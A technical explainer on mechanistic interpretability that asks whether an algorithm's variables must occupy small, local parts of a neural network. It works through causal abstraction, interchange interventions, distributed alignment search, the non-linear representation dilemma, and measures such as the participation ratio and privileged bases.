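# Must an algorithm's variable occupy a small, local part of a neural network?

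## What does it mean for part of a network to hold an algorithm's variable?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained neural network carries out. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs are good, but nobody writes down the resulting procedure. So researchers propose one, usually a short algorithm with named intermediate quantities, and look for those quantities inside the network. For example, an algorithm that compares two pairs of objects may first work out whether the objects in the left pair are equal. If a network carries out that algorithm, some part of it should hold the answer.

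Researchers disagree about how large the part of a network that holds an algorithm's variable can be. One proposal is that it must be small and local, such as a few neurons rather than a pattern spread over a whole layer. Judging this proposal requires a precise account of what "holding a variable" means, and the most developed account comes from the theory of causal models.

### The parts of a network

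A network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, and the numbers it produces on a particular input are its activations. A neuron is one position in the list a layer produces. In the simplest networks, a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same, while the activations depend on the input.

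Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers add their results to the residual stream in turn. An attention head takes information from the residual streams of other tokens and adds it to the current token's. An MLP layer works on each token separately, using neurons of the kind described above. A researcher can therefore look for a variable in single neurons, in attention heads, or in some of the dimensions of the residual stream.

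### Algorithms as causal models

Hierarchical equality is a standard small example. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, written (a = b) = (c = d). AABB and ABCD get "yes", and AABC gets "no". Psychologists have used the task to test whether children and animals can compare relations as well as objects (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it.

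The obvious algorithm has seven variables. Four are the inputs a, b, c and d. The variable B₁ is true when a equals b, and B₂ is true when c equals d. The output is true when B₁ equals B₂. A causal model consists of a list of variables, the "parents" each variable depends on, and a function that computes each variable from its parents. In this one, the parents of B₁ are a and b, and its function checks whether they are equal.

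Such a model also specifies what would happen if a variable had a different value. On the input AABC, B₁ is true and B₂ is false, so the output is false. If we force B₁ to be false and change nothing else, the output becomes true, because two false values are equal. This matters because other algorithms give the same output on every input. One could compute only B₁ and do everything else in a single step. Another could carry a copy of a forward and do all the comparisons at the end. Input-output testing can't distinguish these algorithms, which differ in their intermediate variables. Only an intervention inside the network can show which of those variables, if any, the network uses.

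### Assigning neurons to variables

The theory is older than its use on neural networks. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, asked when a coarse causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. In one of their examples, an election with 99 voters, the detailed model has a variable for each vote, while the coarse model has only the total for each of three groups of 33 voters. This kind of summary fits their most restrictive definition, constructive abstraction, in which the value of each coarse variable depends only on its own group of detailed variables and the groups do not overlap. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this as perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction.

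Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the definition to networks, where the detailed variables are neurons. An assignment of neurons to an algorithm then consists of two things:

- a set of neurons for each algorithm variable, called here the variable's support, with no neuron in two sets (neurons that serve no variable go into a leftover set);
- a translation function for each variable, which turns the activations of its support into one of the variable's values.

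The assignment is correct only if interventions on the network and on the algorithm agree. One can set the neurons in a variable's support to some activations v, run the network, and translate the resulting state into the algorithm's terms. One can also translate v first, set the variable to the translated value, and run the algorithm. A constructive abstraction requires both procedures to produce the same state of the algorithm for every intervention that the translation functions cover, including interventions on several supports at once.

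The definition does not require the network's connections to match the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues note that every neuron may receive input from every neuron in the previous layer, while the algorithm has only a few arrows between its variables. The activations in a support may even correlate with something the variable does not depend on, as long as this does not affect what the rest of the network does.

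### A network built by hand

The 2025 paper on computational explanation contains a network small enough to check with pencil and paper. It has four inputs x₁ to x₄ (standing for a, b, c and d), two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Take every input to be 0 or 1. The neurons of the first hidden layer compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

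If x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two neurons is 1 and the other is 0. We can therefore tell whether x₁ = x₂ from the two neurons together, but not from either one alone. For example, h₁ is 0 both when the inputs are equal and when x₂ is larger.

Write p for h₁ + h₂, which is 1 when the left pair differs and 0 otherwise, and q for h₃ + h₄, which does the same for the right pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output neuron then adds up the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

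y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

The network's answer is "yes" when y is 0. If both pairs match, y is 0. If neither does, the sum is −1.98 and ReLU turns it into 0. If only one pair matches, y is 0.01 and the answer is "no".

The weights must be negative. They sometimes appear as +0.99, but two unequal pairs then give an output of 1.98 and the wrong answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of the network whose output formula has −(1 − ε) in the same places, where ε is a small positive number. The accompanying code, in Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, sets these weights to −0.999999.

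The assignment gives h₁ and h₂ to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂. The second hidden layer goes into the leftover set. The translation function for B₁ returns "true" when h₁ and h₂ are equal and "false" otherwise.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests an assignment by copying activations from the network's run on one input, the source, into its run on another, the base. For example, with (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, the experimenter replaces the values of h₁ and h₂ in the base run with their values from the source run.

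| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | y | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

The same operation on the algorithm sets B₁ in the base run to its value in the source run, false. B₂ is already false in the base run, so B₁ and B₂ now agree and the algorithm's output changes to "yes". The network's output also changes to "yes". Neither original run produced a "yes", so the swap did more than copy the source's answer.

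Using activations from real runs also avoids having to translate activations that no input produces. In the example, no input makes h₁ and h₂ both equal to 1. If an experimenter forced them to those values, p would be 2 and the network would continue as if the left pair differed, but the equality check would translate (1, 1) as "the left pair matches". The assignment is right only if its translation function leaves (1, 1) undefined. Beckers and Halpern's original definition did not allow such gaps. Geiger and colleagues allow them in *Causal Abstraction* and build the translation functions from real runs. They translate the activations a support has on an input into the value the algorithm's variable has on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations in the support but different values of the variable, the assignment fails.

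### Scoring an assignment

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Measuring it for a single variable means performing the swap on pairs of base and source inputs and counting the matches. The hand-built network has 16 possible inputs, and so 256 ordered pairs. Swapping h₁ and h₂ together gives the predicted output in all 256, an IIA of 100%.

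Swapping h₁ alone gives the predicted answer in 176 pairs, or 69%. But even swapping nothing would score 50%, because in half of all pairs the base and the source have the same value of B₁, so the algorithm's output does not change.

Reading a variable off a neuron is also not enough to show that the neuron holds it. The third neuron of the second hidden layer equals p, so its activation reveals B₁ perfectly. Swapping that neuron alone yields an IIA of only 62.5%, because the first two neurons of the layer still carry a comparison made with the base's value of p. Geiger and colleagues made the general point against probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from activations. A probe can succeed on activations that play no causal role in the network's output, whereas an interchange intervention measures the activations' effect on that output.

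In the larger version of the network, each object is a pair of numbers, and each equality has a support of four neurons. With three possible objects in four positions, there are 81 inputs. This gives 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable, and over half a million triples for swapping both variables at once. In the notebook, all 2,048 interchange interventions tested on a network of this design give the predicted output.

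### Changing the coordinates

A network that someone designs by hand can keep its variables in separate neurons. Training seldom produces anything so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what goes wrong with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "u and v", where each input is 0 for false or 1 for true. Its neurons are

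h₁ = 0.94u − 0.34v and h₂ = 0.34u + 0.94v,

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. That happens only when both inputs are 1, so its answers are always right.

Suppose we assign h₁ to the variable "u is true" and h₂ to "v is true". Let the base be u = 0, v = 1, with activations (−0.34, 0.94), and let the source be u = 1, v = 1, with activations (0.60, 1.28). We then replace the base's value of "u is true" with the source's. In the algorithm, both variables are now true, so it returns "true". In the network, the same swap replaces h₁ and gives the activations (0.60, 0.94), which sum to 1.54, so it returns "false". The assignment fails because the two outputs differ.

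The neurons hold u and v, but in coordinates turned by 20 degrees. Rotating (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees the other way produces two new coordinates, equal to u and v respectively. In these coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's changes it to (1, 1). Undoing the rotation gives the neurons activations of (0.60, 1.28), which sum to 1.88, so the network returns "true", as the algorithm does.

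This rotation is an alignment map, an invertible function applied to a layer's activations before variables are assigned to the resulting coordinates. It must be invertible because the rest of the network can only run on activations in their original form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) compare three kinds of alignment map in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, which gives constructive abstraction in its original sense. The linear maps in their experiments are orthogonal matrices, which rotate the space of activations and may also reflect it. Non-linear maps can also bend the space, and they build theirs from an invertible neural network.

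### Distributed alignment search

For a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, as we did in the example. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper, finds a rotation by training.

1. Choose an algorithm and a layer of the network, and fix how many of the new coordinates each variable gets. DAS does not learn this number, which Sutter and colleagues call the intervention size.
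2. Draw a base input and a source input for each variable under test. Run the algorithm with the source values of those variables to obtain the target output.
3. Run the network on the same inputs up to the chosen layer and rotate the activations.
4. Replace the base's coordinates for each variable with those of its source, rotate back, and let the network continue to its output.
5. Measure the distance between the network's output and the target (the usual measure is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the target a low probability). Adjust the rotation by gradient descent, a series of small steps that each reduce this distance, and repeat with new inputs. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout.
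6. Compute the IIA of the finished rotation, preferably on pairs of inputs that played no part in training it.

Step 5 compares only outputs, and DAS never constructs the translation functions for the intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues observe that researchers treat a rotation with a low error as sufficient evidence that suitable functions exist.

DAS can do much better than a search among neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on hierarchical equality and looked for both equalities in its first layer. When they tried groups of neighbouring neurons, the best assignment they found had an IIA of 60%. DAS reached 100% when each equality had eight rotated coordinates, 97% with two and 88% with one. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the data used to train the rotation and each is the best of three runs. Even so, someone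 who searched only among neurons would have rejected an algorithm that fits the network very well after a rotation.

### What "support" refers to

Without an alignment map, the support of a variable is a set of neurons, and its size is the number of neurons that a swap can change. With an alignment map, the support is a set of new coordinates, each of which may depend on every neuron in the layer. In the network for "u and v", the variable "u is true" has a support of one coordinate, but swapping that coordinate changed both neurons, from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). After a rotation, a support of k coordinates is a flat k-dimensional slice of activation space, which can involve every neuron even when k is small. After a non-linear map, the slice may be curved.

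The size of a support therefore means little unless we know the coordinates used to measure it. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found a variable for the relation between two words in 256 of the 768 rotated dimensions at one token. That is a third of the dimensions, but each one could combine values from all 768 neurons.

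Alignment maps must be restricted somehow, because Sutter and colleagues proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that any network matches any algorithm if the maps can be arbitrary. One possible restriction is to limit the size of a variable's support. The question is whether a variable that a network really uses must have a small, local support, and in which coordinates the support must be small.

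## Why does every network match every algorithm when the assignment is unrestricted?

An alignment map relates a network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm's computation by itself. Sutter and colleagues used this to prove that, under five assumptions, any network matches any algorithm when arbitrary maps are allowed. The match holds for all interchange interventions, including those on several variables at once.

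### The five assumptions

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images qualify, but inputs that can be any real number do not.
2. No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give that output. No input has to produce this setting.
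4. The network has enough room. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in an order that fits the order in which the algorithm computes its variables, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task. It gives the algorithm's answer on every input when nobody intervenes.

The second assumption can fail in a ReLU network. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, the first two neurons are both 0 whether the left pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1). The hidden layers no longer contain the first object, so no alignment map could match that network to the algorithm that carries a copy of it forward.

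Transformers seldom lose information in this way. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring computer rounding, a transformer with random weights gives different inputs different activations with probability one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, extended the result to trained models with smooth activation functions. They proved that random weights have zero probability of making two given prompts collide, and that gradient descent does not move the weights to values that would. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models without finding a collision, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations.

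The third assumption can fail in a language model whose vocabulary is very large compared with its number of dimensions, since some tokens may then never be the most likely output. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. The fifth assumption is hard to avoid, because if a network gives wrong answers without any intervention, its outputs already differ from the algorithm's.

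### How the proof builds the map

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. If a layer holds none of the algorithm's variables, the map leaves its neurons unchanged. Otherwise, the construction has four steps.

1. **Number the activations.** Only countably many lists of activations can occur in the layer before anyone intervenes there. There are uncountably many real numbers, so each list can have a number of its own. The map makes every new coordinate a number of this kind. Each coordinate then identifies the whole list of activations and, by the second assumption, the input behind it.
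2. **Read off the variables.** The translation function for a variable looks up which input the number in its coordinate belongs to. It then runs the algorithm on that input and returns the variable's value, taking into account any swaps in earlier layers.
3. **Choose what each swap does.** An interchange intervention puts the source's number into the variable's coordinate, while the spare coordinate keeps the base's number. No ordinary run produces this mixture, because in an ordinary run all the coordinates identify the same activations. The map is therefore still undefined at this point, and we can choose which activations the mixture turns back into. The two numbers reveal the base and the source, which is enough to work out the output the algorithm predicts. By the third assumption, some activations make the rest of the network give that output, so we choose those.
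4. **Keep the map invertible.** Each mixture needs activations that nothing else uses. A small enough change to the activations leaves the network's top answer the same, so uncountably many settings lead to each output. The mixtures and the ordinary runs use up only countably many. A last piece of bookkeeping extends the map to all other activations.

The first and third steps both use the freedom of the map, but it matters more in the third. A random rotation almost always passes the first step, because countably many points viewed along a random direction almost never line up. But a rotation cannot send each swap to a separately chosen destination.

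### A false match in a two-neuron network

The network for "u and v", which answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, is an example of this with only four inputs. An algorithm can reach the same answers indirectly, by first computing D, which is true when u and v differ, and then answering "true" if u is true and D is false.

On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the activations are (0, 0), (−0.34, 0.94), (0.94, 0.34) and (0.60, 1.28). Each neuron has a different value on each input, so either one is enough to identify the input. We can assign h₁ to D and keep h₂ as the spare. With no alignment map, swapping h₁ gives the predicted answer in 11 of the 16 ordered pairs of base and source. It fails in these five:

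| Base (u, v) | Source (u, v) | Activations after the swap | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer | Replacement activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.34) | false | true | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.60, 0.34) | false | true | (1, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1.28) | false | true | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.94) | true | false | (−1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.94, 1.28) | true | false | (0, −1) |

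The alignment map can now exchange the activations after each of these swaps with the replacement in the same row, and leave every other point of the plane fixed. Applying this map twice restores every point, so it is invertible. It does not move the activations that the four inputs produce, yet all 16 swaps now give the algorithm's answer, so the IIA is 100%. The map is a list of five corrections, and D's support is a single coordinate.

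No rotation achieves this. If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0), the source's activations differ from the base's by (−0.94, −0.34). The difference is the same if the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1). After a rotation, or any other linear map, the swap must therefore change h₁ + h₂ by the same amount in both cases. But the algorithm requires the sum to rise from 1.28 to above 1.8 in the first case and to fall from 1.88 to 1.8 or less in the second.

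### Why one coordinate is enough

The general proof does not require a variable to occupy many coordinates either. Sutter and colleagues give each variable exactly one new coordinate, so the theorem holds even if each variable may occupy only one.

Counting coordinates is informative only if each one has a limited effect. After a rotation, swapping k coordinates changes the activations only within a flat k-dimensional slice, and the size of the change depends linearly on the difference between source and base. If the map is arbitrary, however, one coordinate can identify the layer's entire state, and changing it can give the neurons any activations. A limit of one coordinate then excludes nothing that a limit of one hundred would allow. To exclude false matches, a limit on size must either be combined with a limit on the map or count something other than the map's coordinates.

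The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. The construction does not guarantee that the map is continuous, and it requires knowing exactly how the network responds to every swap. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not establish whether training on a limited number of examples could find such a map, and they tested this by experiment.

### Training the maps on small networks

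Their main test used the hierarchical equality task and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. Each of the task's four objects was a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. They compared identity, orthogonal and non-linear maps. With the identity map, a search built the set of neurons assigned to each variable by adding one neuron at a time. The non-linear maps were reversible residual networks, or RevNets, which split the activations into two halves and repeatedly add a learned function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order recovers the original activations.

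For each algorithm, they used 1.28 million interventions to train the maps and 10,000 new ones to test them.

The identity map generally did worst. With orthogonal maps, the IIA for the two equalities dropped substantially in the third layer, which could mean that the network computes the equalities early and has partly merged them into its answer by then. With a ten-layer RevNet, however, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the network holds the equalities.

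The largest RevNets also reached over 80% on networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing about equality, so the high score must come from the map. As training went on, simpler maps came to score as high as the largest RevNets.

A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The input was six objects, and the right answer was "true" if the middle pair matched and at least one outer pair did too. The And-Or algorithm computes whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does. The And-Or-And algorithm checks the middle pair together with each outer pair in turn, and returns "true" if either check succeeds. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the And-Or-And variables in its second layer and another to hold the And-Or variables.

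Orthogonal maps showed which algorithm each network was trained on. From the second layer on, the network trained on And-Or-And scored almost perfectly for that algorithm and about 75% for the other. The network trained on And-Or scored almost perfectly for And-Or and about 65% for And-Or-And. With RevNets, which are more flexible, both networks scored almost perfectly for both algorithms. This is stronger evidence than the random networks provide, because orthogonal maps had found a correct difference between the networks, and it disappeared with the more flexible maps.

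### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. The variable's support was half the dimensions in the middle layer.

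Of the four model sizes tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet RevNets used as alignment maps gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. RevNets also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, though less accurately than with the randomly initialised ones. The paper suggests that the activations of these small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes them harder for the map to separate.

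The theorem does not cover models that fail the task, but the third step of its proof shows why they can still score well on IIA. IIA counts only runs with a swap, and after a swap the map can set activations that make even these models produce the right name. The map only has to identify the sentences and encode which activations favour which name.

The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet had a near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including those before that step. RevNets of one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Orthogonal maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

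These maps were hard to train. On the random 31-million-parameter model, the training loss stayed flat for thousands of steps before suddenly dropping, and the two smallest models needed higher numerical precision. In a repeat with five differently seeded versions of the largest model, one version never learned the task, and for another the RevNet found no alignment after full training. Sutter and colleagues attributed the second failure to poor training of the map. The alignments with random models also depended on the map having seen the same names in training.

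### An algorithm that the maps failed to match

Under all three kinds of map, the algorithm that carries a copy of the first object forward had an IIA near 50% on the trained network, which is no better than guessing between "yes" and "no".

Sutter and colleagues found no collisions among 1.28 million random inputs, in a search repeated with ten random seeds. They therefore saw no sign that the network had discarded the first object, which would violate the second assumption. When trained on the full 1.28 million interventions, the RevNet never scored above 55% on its own training data, so the trouble was not just a failure to generalise. With only 1,000 interventions, it scored above 99%. The RevNet could memorise a few swaps but was too small for the function that the theorem describes.

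Distances between activations suggest why this function is so hard to learn. In the third layer, the smallest distance between activations for inputs with different equality values was about 45 times the smallest distance for inputs with the same values. At the input, the ratio was about two. Training had pushed together the activations for inputs that have different objects but agree on both equalities. One could still in principle identify the first object from the activations, but the differences were tiny, and a map would have to magnify them enormously.

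Limiting the map's capacity can therefore exclude some false matches in practice, but not reliably. The same kind of map matched the equalities in random networks, and a larger one might match the copied object too.

### The dilemma

If researchers allow only linear alignment maps, the theorem no longer applies, but they are then assuming that networks encode their variables linearly, which may be one of the things they want to find out. Linear maps may miss a variable that a network encodes non-linearly. If researchers allow non-linear maps to catch such variables, a high IIA no longer shows that the network uses them. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

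How serious this problem is depends partly on how often networks use non-linear encodings. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use them, but as of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as non-linear, but Geiger and colleagues cite the same research as evidence of linear features with more than one dimension. A circle lies in a plane, so a rotation can isolate it if the variable is allowed two coordinates.

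Linear maps can also produce spurious matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network into a variable that passes the intervention test.

Researchers who used probes faced a similar problem, since a powerful enough probe can learn a variable from activations that barely encode it. They tried penalising complex probes and checking how much a probe could memorise, but never agreed on a solution. For alignment maps, one could likewise plot accuracy against complexity, but there is no standard for how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. In the Pythia results, for example, the IIA of orthogonal maps followed the model's own progress. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests a linear encoding, but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Those maps also sometimes scored higher than the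 model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear encoding of the variable, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity case by case.

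## What exactly is required to be small or local?

Because an arbitrary alignment map can fit any variable into one coordinate, a useful limit on size must count something in the network or apply only to simple maps. When researchers call a variable's support small, local or sparse, they may mean any of five things:

- Few neurons: a swap changes only a small share of a layer's neurons.
- Few dimensions: a swap moves the activations within a low-dimensional subspace, which may involve every neuron.
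- Disjoint supports: different variables do not share neurons or, in a weaker version, do not share dimensions.
- One component: the support lies inside a single named part of the architecture, such as one attention head, one layer or one token's residual stream.
- Few active features: on any one input, only a few of the features (properties of the input) that the network can represent are present.

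### Neurons and dimensions

A direction in a layer of n neurons is a list of n weights whose squares add up to 1. If a variable lies along one direction, swapping the variable's value changes each neuron in proportion to that neuron's weight. The direction (1, …, 1)/√n has only one dimension, but a swap along it changes all n neurons. If n is 1,000, each neuron changes by about 0.03 for each unit of movement along the direction.

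A block of 50 neurons in the same layer is far more local, because a swap leaves the other 950 neurons unchanged. But it has 50 dimensions, so the swap can change the activations in 50 independent ways. A limit of ten dimensions would accept the direction and reject the block, while a limit of 100 neurons would do the opposite. A small set of neurons always has few dimensions, though, because any ten neurons span exactly ten dimensions.

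### Sharing between variables

Small supports can overlap. If one variable occupies neurons 1 and 2 and another occupies neurons 2 and 3, swapping one variable can disturb the other. Supports that don't overlap can be large, as when two variables each occupy half of a 1,000-neuron layer.

Variables can also share neurons without sharing dimensions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) describes three cases in a plane, which we can picture as a layer of two neurons. In the first, each of two variables has its own neuron. In the second, the two variables lie along perpendicular directions that are not the axes, such as (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Each variable then involves both neurons, but we can still change one variable without changing the other. The third case has three variables, whose directions cannot all be perpendicular. If the directions are 120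 degrees apart, moving one unit along one of them shifts the reading along each of the others by −0.5. Fitting more features into a space than it has dimensions is called superposition.

An algorithm can pass every intervention test without its variables occupying disjoint sets of neurons, so disjointness is an extra requirement. Beckers and Halpern had conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, if an algorithm matches a system under every intervention, each of its variables must correspond to a separate group of the system's variables. Englberger and Dhami offer their examples, including the case of two perpendicular directions, as counterexamples.

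### Components

An attention head is one component, but its output can be spread across many coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a head often works in 64 or 128 dimensions and adds its result to the residual stream through a matrix. If the residual stream has 768 dimensions, a 64-dimensional head's output lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, but it can change all 768 coordinates. An MLP layer is also one component, but it typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, or 3,072 in this example.

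Conversely, five neurons in five different layers are few, but no single layer contains them. Counting neurons also requires a convention, because a transformer applies the same MLP neurons at every token position. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a neuron separately at each position, so one neuron that matters at ten positions counts as ten.

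### Activity

The number of active features describes a single input, not where the network holds a variable. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data in which each feature is zero with a fixed probability. With 1,000 features and a probability of 0.99, about ten features are active on a typical input, yet each may involve every neuron. A single neuron may also hold a variable that is active on every input. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and "sparse" refers to how few features are active at once.

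### Measuring the spread

The simplest measure of how many neurons a direction involves is the number of non-zero weights. This count treats tiny and large weights alike. If one neuron has 99% of the squared weight and 100 others share the remaining 1%, the count is still 101.

The participation ratio avoids this problem. For weights w₁ to wₙ whose squares add up to 1, it is

1 / (w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + … + wₙ⁴).

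If k neurons have equal weights, each weight is 1/√k, the fourth powers add up to 1/k, and the ratio is k. In the example with 101 neurons, the ratio is 1.02. Physicists often use the sum of fourth powers itself, which they call the inverse participation ratio. *Relating Topological Determinants of Complex Networks to Their Spectral Properties* (2017) uses it to distinguish vectors spread evenly over all the nodes of a network from vectors concentrated on a few.

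The formula extends to subspaces. For a k-dimensional subspace, neuron i's share sᵢ is the sum of its squared weights over k perpendicular unit directions that span the subspace. The shares add up to k, and the participation ratio is k² / (s₁² + … + sₙ²).

| Support in a layer of 1,000 neurons | Dimensions | Neurons with non-zero weight | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 |
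| The direction (1, …, 1)/√1000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A random direction | 1 | 1,000 | about 334 |
| A block of 50 neurons | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A random 50-dimensional subspace | 50 | 1,000 | about 960 |

A random direction scores only a third of the maximum because some of its weights are large by chance, so a ratio of 300 in this layer is not evidence of localisation.

In the two-neuron network for "u and v", the variable "u is true" has the direction (0.94, 0.34) and a participation ratio of 1.26. That is close to one neuron, and swapping h₁ alone gives the predicted answer in 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source. But the ratio measures only the direction's weights, and a neuron with a small weight can still matter if the next layer multiplies its activation by a large number.

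Other measures suit other purposes. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) lists six properties that a measure of sparsity should have, and finds that only the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, has all six. One of these properties is that joining a list of numbers to a copy of itself should not change its score. Doing so doubles the participation ratio, which is what we want when measuring how many neurons a variable occupies.

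### Why "few neurons" depends on the basis

All these scores can change when the coordinates change. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) studies networks that learn to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. After training, the weights rise and fall in regular waves across the possible input numbers. With 97 numbers, a pure wave has a participation ratio of about 65. In Fourier coordinates, where each coordinate measures the strength of one wave, the same wave has a ratio of at most 2. The paper therefore computes the inverse participation ratio after a Fourier transform.

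The claim that a variable occupies few neurons is informative about the network only if the neurons are special coordinates. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in the architecture makes its directions special, such as a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so we cannot rotate an MLP layer's activations without changing what the network computes.

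The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Attention heads and MLP layers exchange information with it through matrices, so we can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to compensate. This changes every coordinate but leaves the model's outputs the same. The number of coordinates a variable occupies there may therefore reflect an accident of training more than the algorithm.

The choice of basis makes a large practical difference. When Arora and colleagues looked for the components behind subject-verb agreement, they needed about 100 times fewer MLP activations than MLP outputs, which are those activations after a matrix has mixed them. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask whether features line up with its axes, but it does not guarantee that they do.

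### Special coordinates in the residual stream

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates sometimes reached values above 6 or below −6, far outside the usual range. If the axes were arbitrary, each feature should contribute roughly 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, so no small group of coordinates should stand out in this way.

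They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. For a list with a mean of zero, kurtosis equals n divided by the participation ratio. A random direction has a participation ratio of about n/3, so its kurtosis is about 3. The activations had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. But the model did not need the original axes. Rotating a version of the trained model barely changed its error, and models trained with a separate random rotation for each layer performed just as well.

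The researchers ruled out two other causes and suspected Adam, a training method that scales each weight's update separately. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred coordinates. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent.

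Outlier coordinates do not necessarily hold variables of the algorithm under study. *BERT Busters* (2021) shows that disabling a few of these coordinates, less than 0.0001% of the model's parameters, severely disrupts BERT. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links them to how often each token occurred in the training text.

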